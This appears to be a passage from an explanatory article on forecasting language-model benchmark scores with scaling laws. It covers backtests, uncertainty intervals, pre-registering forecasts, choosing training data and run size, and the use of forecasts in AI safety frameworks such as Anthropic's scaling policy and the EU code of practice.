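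Their forecasts of 54% and 87% on SWE-bench Verified for January 2026 differed only in the setup, so a later score can test either forecast only if its setup matches. The benchmark also has faulty tests. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and a report in The Decoder, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in February 2026, selecting ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions.

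That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every problem correctly might therefore score only about 84%, which is below the higher forecast. The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises their scores. So whether or not agents score near 87%, the result would not show whether they had become as capable as the forecast implied.

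### Conditions that a forecast has to name

Two people can agree on a model's abilities and still forecast very different scores because they have different tests in mind. A forecast that others can check should state:

- **The stage of training.** Say whether the score is for the pretrained model or the released one. For the released one, give the planned recipe and compute for reinforcement learning.
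- **The practice the model has had.** Say whether its training includes instruction data or questions like those in the test, and whether evaluators will fine-tune it first.
- **The prompt.** Fix the number of solved examples, the maximum length and whether the answer options appear in it.
- **The length of reasoning.** Set a limit in tokens, and say what happens to answers that reach it.
- **The attempts.** Give their number and the rule for scoring them. Counting a question as solved if any attempt succeeds is very different from making the model choose one final answer.
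- **The tools.** Name the software around the model, its access to the internet and any limits on time or cost. If developers may improve the setup before the test, the forecast is for the best available system and not for the model alone.
- **The version of the benchmark.** Say how later corrections to faulty items will affect the score.

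## Testing a forecast and deciding what it can be used for

Anyone can check a well-specified forecast once the target run ends, but by then the developer has paid for the run. To judge a method beforehand, the developer needs a backtest, a trial of the method on models whose scores are already known.

### Holding out the largest runs

The most direct backtest fits a curve to the smaller runs of a ladder and predicts the largest ones. Leaving out randomly chosen runs would be too easy a test, because most of them fall between other runs and the curve only has to interpolate. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends combining held-out scales with repeated seeds and checking the errors for a trend. If the held-out losses are higher than predicted, and the gap grows with budget, the real curve is probably flattening sooner than the fitted one.

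Moving the cut-off gives more tests from the same runs. Suppose a ladder has six compute budgets, each three times the one before. Fits to the first three, four and five budgets produce three forecasts at an extrapolation factor of 3, two at 9 and one at 27. If the typical errors at these factors are 1, 2 and 3 points, the error grows by about a point with each threefold step. If that trend continued, the error would be about 5 points at a factor of 243, but the ladder has no run that far beyond the fitted budgets. Testing a forecast at that distance requires larger intermediate models, like the six that Marin trained for Delphi.

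An error also means little until we know how much the score changed. If a benchmark rises by three points between the largest fitted run and the held-out one, a forecast that misses by two points is hardly better than assuming no change. If it rises by forty points, the same miss is excellent. A simple measure of this is

skill = 1 − (error of the method / error of the baseline)

which is 33% in the first case and 95% in the second. Besides "no change", useful baselines are a straight line against the logarithm of compute and the score of a published model of similar size. The second of these can be hard to beat, as the Qwen2-72B comparison showed for Clustering-On-Difficulty.

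A method can also fail a backtest because the small models were badly tuned. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted loss laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million. They varied how many combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, they tried at each scale. With 4 combinations no law was visible, and with 16 they could not estimate one reliably. With 64 the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256.

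Small models need more tuning because fewer settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Someone who tries four combinations at each size therefore has a 28% chance of getting that close with the smaller model and a 73% chance with the larger one. The small models will often look worse than they would with better tuning, by an amount that varies from size to size.

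Even with good tuning, long extrapolations can be unreliable. The team fitted the law separately to several different samples of 128 runs. The curves agreed near the data, but their estimates of the floor E, which mostly determines a long extrapolation, varied widely.

### Stating an interval

Even when the floor is known, uncertainty grows with distance. Above a known floor, a power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes. If n runs scatter around that line with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the fitted line at a point x is

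σ × √(1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

where x is the logarithm of compute and x̄ is its average over the runs. The table applies this to five runs spread evenly over a hundredfold range of compute.

| Extrapolation factor | Standard error of the forecast |
|---|---|
| 1 (the largest run itself) | 0.77σ |
| 10 | 1.34σ |
| 100 | 1.95σ |
| 1,000 | 2.57σ |

These figures are too small for a real forecast because they assume that the power law and its floor are correct. Refitting with other formulas and cut-offs shows how much those assumptions matter. The forecaster should then add the variation between runs of the same recipe. In *DataDecide*, for some datasets, the scores of 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in random seed had a standard deviation of up to 2 points on most tasks. With a standard deviation of 2 points, even a perfect forecast of the average score would miss a single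 run's score by about 1.6 points on average.

If a method's 90% intervals are well calibrated, about nine in ten should contain the true score. Checking this takes many forecasts, because even a well-calibrated method would miss three or more out of ten independent forecasts 7% of the time. Ten benchmark scores from one target run are weaker evidence than scores from ten separate runs, because a single error in the predicted loss shifts all ten forecasts together.

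Few methods have passed such a check. The intervals from the neural network of Hu, Pan and colleagues came close to their stated coverage. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) gives 95% intervals for models on two public leaderboards, and nearly all the intervals contained the observed score. Most were also narrow, except those for GPQA and MuSR, which matters because very wide intervals can easily achieve high coverage. Most of the width came from variation that the model's estimated abilities did not explain, so more data for estimating the constants would narrow the intervals only a little.

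### Registering the forecast

A backtest also lets the forecaster try many methods and choose one that makes the forecast look accurate. *DataDecide* fitted eight versions of a scaling law to all its smaller models and predicted the accuracy of its 1-billion-parameter models, which took only about 2.3 times as much compute to train as the largest models in the fit.

| Version of the law | Average error in points |
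|---|---|
| Two-step, three constants for the loss, with an added point at zero loss and without early checkpoints | 2.6 |
| Two-step, three constants for the loss | 3.1 |
| Two-step, two constants for the loss (no floor) | 3.2 |
| Direct, from model size and data | 17.4 |
| Direct, from compute | 42.3 |
| Two-step, separate terms for model size and data | 65.4 |

The table leaves out two variants with errors of 2.8 and 2.9 points. The worst fit was bound to be unstable because every model had 100 training tokens per parameter, so the runs cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of data. The two direct versions each have seven constants, so their failure is weak evidence about the two-constant direct law that Krajewski and colleagues used.

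Someone who tried all eight versions after seeing the results could report an error of 2.6 points and leave out the other seven. Registering the forecast before the run prevents this if the record has a public date and fixes the formula, the runs to exclude, the predicted score and its interval. The record should also include a criterion for failure. A developer who makes several forecasts has to register all of them, because one may succeed by luck.

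### How many tasks are predictable

The least favourable evidence comes from Lourie and colleagues, who in 2025 re-examined all 46 tasks from the study by Gadre and colleagues. They plotted scores against the loss on held-out text and asked whether the points followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. This was true of 18 tasks, or 39%. They sorted the other 28 into five kinds:

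| Pattern | What happens as the loss falls |
|---|---|
| Inverse | Scores get worse |
| Nonmonotonic | Scores change direction |
| Noisy | Scores improve but scatter widely |
| Trendless | Scores show no clear relation to the loss |
| Breakthrough | Scores stay low and then rise steeply |

Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of held-out text used to measure loss can reverse a comparison between training datasets. Gadre and colleagues had trained some models on C4 and others on RedPajama, a more varied collection. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models did better at equal loss when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models did better when it was measured on code in 100 programming languages. On HellaSwag, the two groups followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models looked far better when it was measured on the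 code.

A likely reason is that C4 contains little code. A model trained on C4 has to be strong in general to predict code as well as a RedPajama model does, so when the two have equal loss on code, the C4 model does better on other tasks. Because the reversal arises from comparing models at equal loss, it doesn't affect a developer who compares the scores of models trained with equal compute.

Finally, Lourie and colleagues checked whether the trends were the same in another study. They took ten tasks that Gadre and colleagues shared with *DataDecide*, measured the C4 loss of 200 saved models from the second study, and found clear differences on three tasks:

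- MMLU scores rose in both studies, but the shape of the curve and the amount of noise were very different.
- CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in the first study and followed a clean trend in the second. The first study had used fewer answer options.
- BoolQ scores had no trend in *DataDecide*, whose models covered only a narrow range of loss. A trend was easier to see among the models of Gadre and colleagues, which covered a wider range.

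The studies also differed in architecture, prompts and the number of solved examples. The first study's evaluation software contained wrong answers for Social IQa, so Lourie and colleagues left that task out of their analysis. A forecaster who sees an irregular curve should check the answer key and the prompt before attributing the irregularity to the model.

### Why other studies look more favourable

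The 39% is compatible with average errors of two or three points because the studies covered different cases. Lourie and colleagues looked at every task in the collection. Gadre and colleagues forecast an average over the 17 tasks on which a small model already did clearly better than chance. Krajewski and colleagues fitted only runs that scored at least five points above chance, and Xu and colleagues set aside the items with no usable trend. These three selections are reasonable, but each removes cases that would count as irregular.

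Most of the models tested on the 46 tasks were also small, with only a few above a billion parameters. A task that seems to have no trend among small models may have a clear one among larger models, as BoolQ did when the range of loss was wider.

The choice of metric may also explain some of the disagreement, because Lourie and colleagues used ordinary benchmark scores and the loss on general text rather than the smoother task loss or bits per byte.

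The largest difference is probably in how the studies define success. Lourie and colleagues examined the shape of the curve, while most forecasting studies report the distance between the forecast and the result. A benchmark on which every model stays at chance counts as trendless, yet a forecast of "still at chance" would be exactly right. A breakthrough task does not follow their straight line, but they note that an S-shaped curve describes it better, and the usual two-step method fits such a curve. Conversely, a task can follow a straight line closely in small models and depart from it in larger ones.

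The 39% figure is good evidence against assuming that a benchmark is predictable because another benchmark was, or because the same one was predictable in someone else's setup. It is not the probability that a forecast will succeed. Lourie and colleagues add that their result describes current practice, and that better techniques might make more tasks predictable.

### Published forecasts compared

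| Forecast | Target | Extrapolation factor | Error | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marin (Delphi) | Pretraining loss | 333 | Less than 0.2% | Before the run |
| *GPT-4 Technical Report* | Part of HumanEval | At least 1,000 | Very small on the 23 problems shown, no figure | Before training ended |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | ARC Challenge | 3,800 | Slightly too low, no figure | Published with the result |
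| van Adrichem and colleagues | GSM8K | About 1,000 | Within 3 points | Published with the result |
| Bhagia and colleagues | Eight benchmarks | 80 and 200 | 3.8 and 4.2 points | Published with the result |
| Xu and colleagues | Eight benchmarks | 27 | 1.6 points, or 2.7 without the anchor | Published with the result |
| Gadre and colleagues | Average of 17 tasks | 24 | 0.05% to 2.9% of the error rate | Published with the result |
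| Chen and colleagues | Six benchmarks | 5 and 10 | Up to 5% and 10% of each score | Published with the result |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Twelve benchmarks | Up to 6.7 | 2.0 points | Published with the result |
| Hu, Liu and colleagues | HumanEval | 2.5 | About 0.1 points or less, at scores of 4% to 6% | Published with the result |
| *DataDecide* | Ten benchmarks | 2.3 | 3.1 points | Published with the result |

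Only the first two forecasts are reported to have been registered before the result was known. One is for a loss, and the other is for part of a single benchmark. For the rest, readers cannot tell how many other methods the researchers tried first.

Errors should grow with the extrapolation factor, but those in the table do not, mostly because the targets differ. The longest extrapolations predict a loss or a single benchmark, or use a method that gives the small models hints. Bhagia and colleagues extrapolated furthest for a whole set of ordinary benchmarks, and their error of about four points is the most informative figure for that kind of forecast. Failed forecasts are also less likely to be published, so a developer's own backtests are a better guide than the table.

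### Choosing training data

A developer choosing the better of two datasets needs only the order of their scores. In *DataDecide*, 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted this order at 1 billion parameters about 80% of the time, and each took about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter model. The study compared 25 datasets, which form 300 pairs and include well-known collections of web text, filtered versions of them and mixtures. The team trained three models with different random seeds for every dataset and size, 1,050 in total. They counted a dataset as the better of a pair if its three 1-billion-parameter models had the higher average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

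The result depends heavily on the benchmark. On ARC Easy, models trained with a hundred-thousandth of the target compute ranked the datasets usefully. HellaSwag needed much more compute, and on BoolQ rankings beat guessing only when they came from partly trained versions of the target models. A benchmark is good for ranking datasets if scores vary little between random seeds, as on MMLU, or if the datasets lead to very different scores, as on ARC Easy.

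Scoring small models by the probability of the correct answer helped most on benchmarks where they solved almost nothing. On the programming benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP, it raised the share of correct decisions from little better than guessing to about 80%. It made no difference on two mathematics benchmarks, which became predictable only when the team also used this probability as the target score. That score is less useful to someone who wants to know how many problems a model will solve.

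The eight scaling-law versions may have failed to beat a ranking at one size because extrapolation magnifies noise. Suppose dataset A will beat dataset B by 2 points in the large model, and each forecast has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 points. A will then have the higher forecast only 68% of the time. If A leads by 1.5 points in the small models and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point, comparing those scores directly gives the right order 86% of the time.

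However, a ranking at one size cannot show whether one dataset will overtake another at larger scale. *DataDecide* often found such crossings, although its 80% accuracy implies that they rarely changed the winner. They may matter more over larger jumps in scale, which *DataDecide* does not test because it stops at 1 billion parameters. It also uses only one ratio of tokens to parameters. An accuracy of 80% is good enough to discard the weakest of 25 datasets, but choosing among the last few requires a comparison at larger scale.

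Comparisons between network designs raise a similar problem. *Small-Scale Experiments* compares two positions for the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network in a stable range. "Pre-norm" puts them before each main block and "post-norm" puts them after. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted a loss law to each design at 4 and 34 million parameters and checked it at 134 million. Pre-norm did better at the sizes they tested. The extrapolated curves crossed, with post-norm doing better at larger sizes, when each design had its own floor E, but pre-norm stayed ahead when both had the same floor.

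Which design won the long-range forecast therefore depended on an assumption that the runs could not test. The team chose pre-norm because it was ahead at scales close to those of the runs and was easier to tune. Pre-norm is also the accepted choice in current practice, but the researchers knew this beforehand, so the test was not blind. They limit their method to comparing designs trained on the same data, because the relationship between loss and benchmark scores does not hold when the data changes.

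### Choosing the size of a run

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) argues that scaling laws make large models a safer investment, because developers can calculate the resources a given result will take and compare the cost with the result's value. This works well for loss, but for a benchmark score, a forecast error of a few points can correspond to a large difference in the compute needed.

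Under the direct law −ln Q = A / C^α with the earlier example's constants, a model scores 20% at 10^20 FLOP, 40% at 10^21 and 70% at 4.7 × 10^22. If the model scores only 67% at that last budget and the curve is otherwise as steep as predicted, reaching 70% would have taken 1.6 times as much compute. The table lists this factor for other targets.

| Target score | Extra compute if the model falls 3 points short | If it falls 5 points short |
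|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 70% | 1.6 times | 2.2 times |
| 90% | 3.1 times | 5.9 times |

Roughly, an error of e points changes the compute needed by a factor of 10^(e/s), where s is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in compute. In this example, s is 14 at a score of 70% but only 5 at 90%, so an error that hardly matters in the middle of the curve can decide whether a target near the top is affordable.

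A developer who buys only the compute forecast to reach a target has about an even chance of missing it. If the forecast error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points, a 90% chance of reaching 70% requires aiming for 73.8%, which takes 1.9 times the compute. It may be cheaper to spend some of the money for that extra compute on a better ladder, or to settle for a lower target.

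The forecast is more useful for comparing plans whose predictions share the same errors. If a developer is choosing between a large model and a smaller one trained on more text, an error in the estimated loss floor shifts both predicted losses equally, so their order stays the same.

### Forecasting for safety

Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic were also among the first to describe the safety problem. Harmful abilities might appear abruptly, as GPT-3's skill at arithmetic did, even after tests on smaller models had found no sign of them. They compare predicting a particular ability to forecasting the weather on a single day, which is harder than predicting seasonal averages.

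Methods that measure very low success rates or give models hints have since weakened the claim that such jumps come without warning. These methods don't address the same paper's second concern, which is that people can give a language model any input, so nobody knows all of its abilities, even after training. For example, one company adapted GPT-3 for a fantasy game called AI Dungeon, and players found that they could steer it to any subject. A benchmark forecast covers only abilities that somebody has thought of and written a test for.

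**Company frameworks.** Companies can test models at set increases in compute instead of relying on a forecast. In 2025 Anthropic's policy required full testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better training methods) or after six months of fine-tuning, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). That testing had to include forecasting. The institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists the policy's version at the time as 2.2, from May 2025. Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0 in February 2026, according to its page *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (April 2026), so the fourfold trigger may no longer apply.

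A fixed interval limits the surprise but does not remove it. Under the direct law above, a fourfold increase in compute raises a score from 5% to 12%. Single abilities can improve faster. On the steeper curve used earlier for the items of an invented benchmark, the same increase raises the chance of success from 5% to 24%.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The experts who led the drafting of the Act's code of practice expected the duties for such models to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The code is voluntary, and companies may show in other ways that they comply with the law. According to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules apply to new models from August 2025, and enforcement starts in August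 2026.

The safety chapter of July 2025, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, contains several duties that involve forecasting:

- Companies define measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.
- They estimate when they will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.
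- They run lighter tests at trigger points during development. They choose and justify these points themselves, for example by training compute, time or stage of development.
- They apply a safety margin when judging whether a risk is acceptable. It has to allow for later improvements in capability, for tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability, and for how accurate similar assessments have been in the past.
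- They describe how future versions of the model may differ in capability.

The duty to estimate dates is the closest to the forecasts discussed here, but it covers when a company will reach a tier and does not require a predicted score for a planned training run. It also prescribes no method or accuracy, so trends by release date may satisfy it as well as a ladder would. The safety margin's reference to past accuracy is potentially more demanding, since a company can only allow for past errors if it has kept a record of its forecasts.

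Some developers' documents already use similar terms. A November 2025 framework on the website of METR (2025), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, promises estimates of when models may reach higher tiers, as well as trigger points for both light and full evaluations. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, proposes reserving the most expensive safety tests for models above a capability threshold. That would save money, but the threshold must be low enough that no dangerous ability appears below it.

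### Why dangerous abilities are the hard case

If no model can yet carry out a dangerous task, a forecaster has to use the methods for scores near zero, most of which need training examples or worked solutions. These may be instructions for causing harm, so few people can write, share or check them.

Backtests are also scarce, because nobody can test how well a method predicts the appearance of an ability until some model has acquired it. Published backtests mostly cover school mathematics, exam questions and short programs, often chosen because small models already showed a trend. An average error of four points on these benchmarks does not show how large the error would be on a test of cyberattacks, where success may require dozens of correct steps, good tools and training that comes after the forecast.

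Missing a dangerous ability is also much worse than running an unnecessary evaluation, so a safety team should look at the upper end of the interval instead of the central forecast. Suppose missing a dangerous ability is 50 times as bad as having to run a full evaluation. The evaluation is then worth running if the chance that the model has the ability is above 2%. If the forecast is a score of 4%, the danger threshold is 10% and the standard deviation of the error is 3 points, that chance is 2.3%. The team should test the model even though the forecast is less than half the threshold. With so little evidence about the size of the errors, a standard deviation of 3 points would be a guess, and a larger one would strengthen the case for testing.

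The team can still use a forecast to decide when to start testing. If the forecast interval reaches the threshold halfway through the planned run, the team can prepare the evaluation, test saved versions from that point on and have security measures ready before training ends. A low forecast is a much weaker reason to skip a test, because if the forecast is wrong and the ability appears early, the team will have skipped the test that could have detected it.
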